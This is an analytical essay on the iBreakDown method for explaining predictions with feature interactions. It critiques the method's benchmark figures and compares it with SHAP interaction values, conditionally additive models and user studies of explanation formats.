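The procedure has no test of statistical significance, and Biecek and Burzykowski warn that the ranking becomes more random when the dataset is small. *Pros and Cons*, from the R4DS reading group's notes, lists false positives and false negatives among the drawbacks. In Johnny D's ranking, age and the fare:class pair are only 0.039 apart, so a small amount of sampling noise could reverse them. The age bar would then drop by more than a fifth, and the pair's bar would more than double. If noise instead pushed the pair below the 0.185 for class, the joint bar would split into separate bars for fare and class.

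Two features also share a bar if their interaction is larger in absolute value than each of their single-step contributions, however small those are. The interaction of −0.004 between sibsp and parch is already larger than parch's contribution of −0.003. If sibsp's contribution had been 0.003 instead of 0.008, the two would have shared a bar because of an interaction of less than half a percentage point. Repeating the calculation on several random subsets of the reference data is an easy way to check whether a pair still shares a bar. Capping the number of reference rows with the N argument in DALEX makes each run faster but the ranking noisier.

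Gosiewska and Biecek acknowledge that a joint bar merges the two features' own effects with their interaction, and they would like to separate them. Users can already do this by calculating the average with neither feature fixed, with each fixed alone, and with both fixed. For Johnny D's fare and class, these averages are 0.235, 0.379, 0.420 and 0.333, which give an interaction of −0.231. Readers can't tell from the plot's +0.039 that each feature raises the average by itself, or that the two together raise it less than either does alone. It is best to calculate the averages a second time with the earlier features on the path already fixed, because the interaction then shrinks to −0.026.

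Gosiewska and Biecek concede that explanations with interactions may be harder to follow than additive ones, and they call for cognitive studies of how to present them. *Pros and Cons* adds that plots with many variables and interactions fill up with small contributions. The R package limits this clutter by showing ten features by default, but readers must still work out what the combination in a label such as "fare:class = 72:1st" means.

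## Judging the claim: the authors' benchmark and other researchers' responses

Gosiewska and Biecek ran iBreakDown on 28 binary classification datasets to find out how often interactions matter on ordinary data. The datasets came from OpenML100, a public benchmark collection, and had no missing values and fewer than 100 features. On each one they trained a random forest and three gradient boosting models, which add up many small decision trees. The three boosting models used trees of depth 1, 2 and 3, respectively. A tree of depth 1 splits on a single feature, so a sum of such trees is additive. Depth 2 allows interactions between two features, and depth 3 allows interactions among three. They explained 50 observations per model, for a total of 5,600, and counted the feature pairs in each explanation.

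The May 2020 version of the paper puts the share of explanations with an interaction at about 71%. The paper's own tables don't support that figure. A recount gives 36%:

| Model | Explanations with at least one pair | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting, depth 1 | 205 of 1,400 | 15% |
| Boosting, depth 2 | 466 of 1,400 | 33% |
| Boosting, depth 3 | 650 of 1,400 | 46% |
| Random forest | 715 of 1,400 | 51% |
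| All | 2,036 of 5,600 | 36% |

The 2019 version has the same counts. The word "many" in its results section is a fair description of how often explanations include interactions, but "majority" in its conclusion is wrong. The 71% may come from a different count, since 82 of the 112 combinations of dataset and model (73%) have at least one explanation with a pair, but that is a guess. Depth-1 models are additive, so they don't belong in a measure of how often an additive explanation leaves something out of a non-additive model. Without them, the share is 44%.

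Even the 44% figure measures only how often iBreakDown drew a joint bar. The selection rule can leave out large interactions, so their true frequency could be higher. Gosiewska and Biecek single out the dataset OpenML task 3493 because models with interactions predicted better on it than the additive model. They write that the explanations of those models contain at least one interaction. This is true of the forest and the depth-3 model, but in their table, 32 of the 50 explanations of the depth-2 model contain none.

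A joint bar also doesn't show that an additive plot would have misled anyone. iBreakDown gave Johnny D's fare and class a joint bar, but the additive plot was more informative for him. A benchmark of misleading explanations would have to measure the additive explanations, for example by counting how often a contribution changes sign when the variables are taken in a different order. Gosiewska and Biecek present their benchmark as evidence that iBreakDown reduces uncertainty, but they don't report how much contributions vary between orders for either method.

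### Pairs in models without interactions

The depth-1 results are odd because depth-1 models are additive and have no interactions to find. Of the 205 explanations with an interaction pair, 192 come from four datasets: spambase, electricity, wdbc and bank-marketing. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute the results to correlations in the data.

That would make sense if the algorithm averaged over real cases, but it overwrites columns, so an additive model's interactions are exactly zero, however strong the correlation. For example, if f(x) = x₁ + x₂, where the two columns are always equal and average zero, averaging over real cases would give an interaction of −2 for the case (1, 1). Every real case with x₁ = 1 also has x₂ = 1, so each single-step contribution would be 2, and the joint contribution would also be 2 rather than their sum, 4.

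The counts are also evidence against correlation as the cause of the pairs. All three spambase models use the same data, but all 50 explanations of the depth-1 model have at least four pairs, while none of the depth-2 explanations and only two of the depth-3 explanations have any.

Two other causes seem more likely, though both are inferences. The first is the output scale. Boosted classifiers usually add up their trees as log-odds and then convert the sum to a probability, which can create interactions. Converting an additive score can also make Shapley values harder to compute. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove that, for several kinds of additive model, a fast algorithm can compute Shapley values for the additive score, but the problem becomes #P-hard (as hard as a class of counting problems with no known fast solution) once a threshold turns the score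 into a yes or no.

The probability scale probably can't explain the spambase result, though. If all the reference rows were alike, a pair could outrank both its features on that scale only if each feature changed the odds by more than a factor of two, so four pairs would require eight such features in every explanation.

The second possible cause is ties between scores. A shallow model may ignore many of its features, and if no tree uses a feature, its single-step contribution and its interactions with other features are all zero. Rounding errors, or the way the software sorts equal scores, could then rank a pair of unused features above the two individual features and produce a joint bar of zero height. If this happened in the depth-1 models, some of the pairs in the other models may also consist of unused features.

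### Citations, and an argument against joint terms

Other researchers have cited the paper, but there is little direct discussion of its argument, and there seems to be no published rerun of the benchmark. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) cite it in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, a review of common mistakes. They agree that simple approximations can mask interactions, and they warn against expecting one method to suit every purpose. They also warn that overwriting feature values creates unrealistic cases when features are correlated. This problem affects iBreakDown as much as SHAP, and is worse if the model relies on interactions. They recommend starting with a simple model, such as an additive one, and moving to a complex model only if the gain in accuracy is worth it.

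*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) also cites the paper, but objects to models that extend an additive model with joint terms for pairs of features. Because each joint term belongs to two features, a prediction no longer splits into one contribution per feature, and no single plot shows how a feature affects the prediction. The paper instead proposes a conditionally additive local model (CALM), which gives a feature several curves, each for a different group of cases. In a model of bike rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days, with peaks at the morning and evening commutes, and another for days off, with one broad peak around midday. Each prediction uses only one curve per feature, so it is still a sum of one contribution per feature.

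On the bike data, this closes 83% of the accuracy gap between an additive model and one with pairwise terms. Across 24 datasets, CALMs never did worse than the additive baseline. The same idea could improve an explanation of the prediction for the second-class boy by giving the effect of being in second class among children.

But it doesn't remove the arbitrary choice, because the interaction could equally appear as an effect of age among second-class passengers. The CALM training procedure has the same problem. When two features interact, it proposes splitting each by the other, then keeps whichever split improves the fit more and normally drops the second as redundant. A reader sees the interaction under one feature's name, with its condition attached, which is still much better than an unlabelled number.

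### What readers can use

The most relevant evidence about readers comes from parallel work that doesn't cite Gosiewska and Biecek. Tan, Hooker and colleagues' *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) studies global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. They trained simple models to imitate a neural network, then scored the simple models against the real outcomes. The first two rows below show prediction error, where lower is better. The other rows show AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, and higher is better.

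| Dataset | Neural network | Additive | Additive plus pairs | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Loans | 1.91 | 2.35 | 2.13 | 2.66 |
| Magic | 94.06 | 90.75 | 90.75 | 91.44 |
| Pneumonia | 82.18 | 82.24 | 82.23 | 79.38 |
| FICO credit | 79.37 | 79.42 | 79.44 | 78.19 |

Pairs help a great deal for bike rentals but not at all for pneumonia or FICO credit. The OpenML counts vary just as widely. For all three non-additive models, every explanation contains a pair in task 3492 and none does in task 3494. A user can therefore learn little about any particular model from an overall percentage, whether 36 or 71.

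Tan and colleagues then gave 50 people one explanation each of the bike model. All were STEM doctoral students or graduates who had taken a machine learning course. In the first stage, 24 of them saw either additive plots of five features or a decision tree of depth 4. The additive group did better on most tasks. In that group, 75% ranked the top two features correctly, compared with 58% of the tree group, and 33% found an error in the data, compared with 8%. They also took less time, averaging 11.7 minutes compared with 17.5.

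The result was different when participants were asked how the prediction changes when one feature changes, which was the question closest to Gosiewska and Biecek's complaint. With five features, few people in either group answered correctly (33% with the additive plots and 25% with the tree). With two features, everyone with a small tree answered correctly, compared with 14% of those with additive plots. Only 14 people took part in that stage, so the groups were tiny.

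The study also credits readers of additive plots with an insight that is only partly right. Of those with five-feature plots, 42% described higher demand at rush hour, and none of the tree readers did. But the CALM plots of bike rentals show commuting peaks only on working days. An additive plot of the hour can't show that difference, so a reader could give the study's preferred answer and still wrongly expect the peaks on Sundays.

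Neither study compares iBreakDown's joint bars with separate bars. Tan and colleagues compared whole formats, so curves may simply be easier to read than trees. In the CALM study, 25 people answered more accurately from one-feature plots than from heatmaps of feature pairs, but the one-feature plots included the interactions. Together, the results suggest that people find it easier to read one feature at a time, and that an interaction can often be presented that way.

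### Testing explainers on models with known answers

In another parallel study, *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested explanations against models whose inner structure they knew. They answered the title's question with a nuanced "no" and found that errors grew with the number of features and with the number and order of interactions. Their "additive" models are sums of terms, but a term may involve several features, so many of the models contain interactions.

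They generated 2,000 synthetic models and also trained models on four real datasets. They measured error by cosine distance, which is zero when the explanation and the truth point in the same direction. On the three tabular datasets, SHAP's error was between 0.000 and 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. On images of digits, SHAP's error rose to 0.049.

SHAP's near-perfect scores on tabular data don't answer Gosiewska and Biecek's critique, because the test can't check whether the division of credit within a group of linked features misleads anyone. It checks only whether an explainer gives each group the right total, and LIME often fails even that. When a model has a term for two features and the explanation has only separate numbers, the test adds those numbers before comparing them with the truth. The second-class boy's Shapley values of +22 and +49.2 would therefore pass perfectly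 because they add up to 71.2, but so would −7 and +78.2.

### Interactions as separate numbers

The main alternative to a joint bar is the set of SHAP interaction values that Lundberg, Erion and Lee defined in 2018. For features i and j, let S be a set of other features that are already fixed. The interaction that remains is

I(ij | S) = Δ(ij | S) − Δ(i | S) − Δ(j | S)

The method averages this over every possible S, with weight |S|! (p − |S| − 2)! / (p − 1)!, and enters half the result in each of the pair's two cells in a matrix. The diagonal holds what is left of each feature's Shapley value after subtracting the other entries in its row. For the second-class boy, using the group survival rates, the matrix in percentage points is:

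| | Class | Age | Row total (Shapley value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | −7.0 | +29.0 | +22.0 |
| Age | +29.0 | +20.2 | +49.2 |

This separates the individual effects from the interaction, while iBreakDown combines them in a single bar of +71.2. It is also longer, since seven features give seven main effects and 21 interactions, compared with at most seven bars in iBreakDown.

Gosiewska and Biecek acknowledge that the idea is similar to theirs, but object that averaging over all orders makes it hard to assess how stable the explanation is. In Johnny D's prediction, for example, the interaction between fare and class is −0.231 when no other feature is fixed and −0.026 once his age is fixed. If only those three features are considered, the two cases have equal weight, so the interaction value is their average, −0.13. Readers who see only that average can't tell that the interaction almost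 disappears for a child.

The objection is a fair criticism of the usual display, but not a reason to prefer iBreakDown. Software could report the spread of I(ij | S) alongside its average, as Gosiewska and Biecek's check does for Shapley values. iBreakDown ranks this pair by the −0.231 alone, which is even less representative of an eight-year-old than the average is.

A deeper difficulty is that interactions among three features raise the problem of division again. SHAP interaction values add half of a three-way interaction to each of its pairs and subtract a sixth of it from each main effect. The Shapley Taylor index, when limited to pairs, gives each pair a third and leaves the main effects equal to the single-step contributions. For Johnny D's three features, that changes the fare and class interaction from −0.13 to −0.16. The Faith-Shap index instead uses the main effects and interactions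 that best fit the model's average predictions. Reporting every interaction of every size would avoid the choice but would require up to 127 numbers for seven features.

Work on these indices has continued, partly among people close to iBreakDown. Hubert Baniecki, whom Gosiewska and Biecek thank for contributing to the iBreakDown package, co-authored shapiq, a package for computing Shapley interactions. He gives it as a NeurIPS 2024 paper in his list of publications, *Lista publikacji*.

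Ordinary SHAP values can also reveal interactions when they are computed for many cases. R-bloggers' *SHAP Values of Additive Models* (2024) recommends plotting a feature's SHAP values against the feature itself. For an additive model, the points trace the feature's own effect, while interactions make them scatter. On the Titanic data, such a plot would show that being in second class raised the predicted chance of survival for some passengers and lowered it for others.

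### Biecek's later position

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, argue that no single explanation method is best and that some decisions have several equally valid explanations. They compare explanations to magnifying lenses that show different aspects of a model, and they recommend combining several.

This widens the 2019 critique, since no single explanation, including an iBreakDown plot, is enough for a complex model. It also softens the critique, because Gosiewska and Biecek advised readers in 2019 not to rely on LIME, SHAP or Break Down when interactions occur, whereas Biecek and Samek count SHAP among the methods that can serve both developers and end users. On the later view, the two Break Down orders for the second-class boy are both partial descriptions, and it is a mistake to show someone only one.

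Biecek's view of user studies has also changed. In 2019 he and Gosiewska called for extensive cognitive studies of how to present interactions. Biecek and Samek later argued that such studies are unnecessary for tools that only developers will see, and that a method is good if it measurably benefits its intended users. This standard is reasonable, but the OpenML benchmark doesn't meet it, because counting joint bars doesn't show that they helped a developer find a fault or a patient understand a score.

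### Matching the explanation to the user

Biecek and Samek distinguish explanations for people who build and test models from explanations for people affected by the predictions. The first group can handle detail. A developer looking for an unwanted rule about sex and age needs the main effects and the interaction as separate numbers, preferably with their spread, because a single bar for the combined effect can be small when large effects cancel out.

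A customer or patient usually needs something shorter. A joint bar suits a combination with a plain meaning, such as "a child in second class", when the person doesn't need the separate effects. If the person wants to know about one feature, a conditional statement is easier to use, such as "for a child, second class raised the prediction by this much". Shapley values suit someone who wants to divide the gap fairly among the features or compare many cases on one scale. If someone asks what would happen if one feature changed, the best answer is to change it and run the model again.
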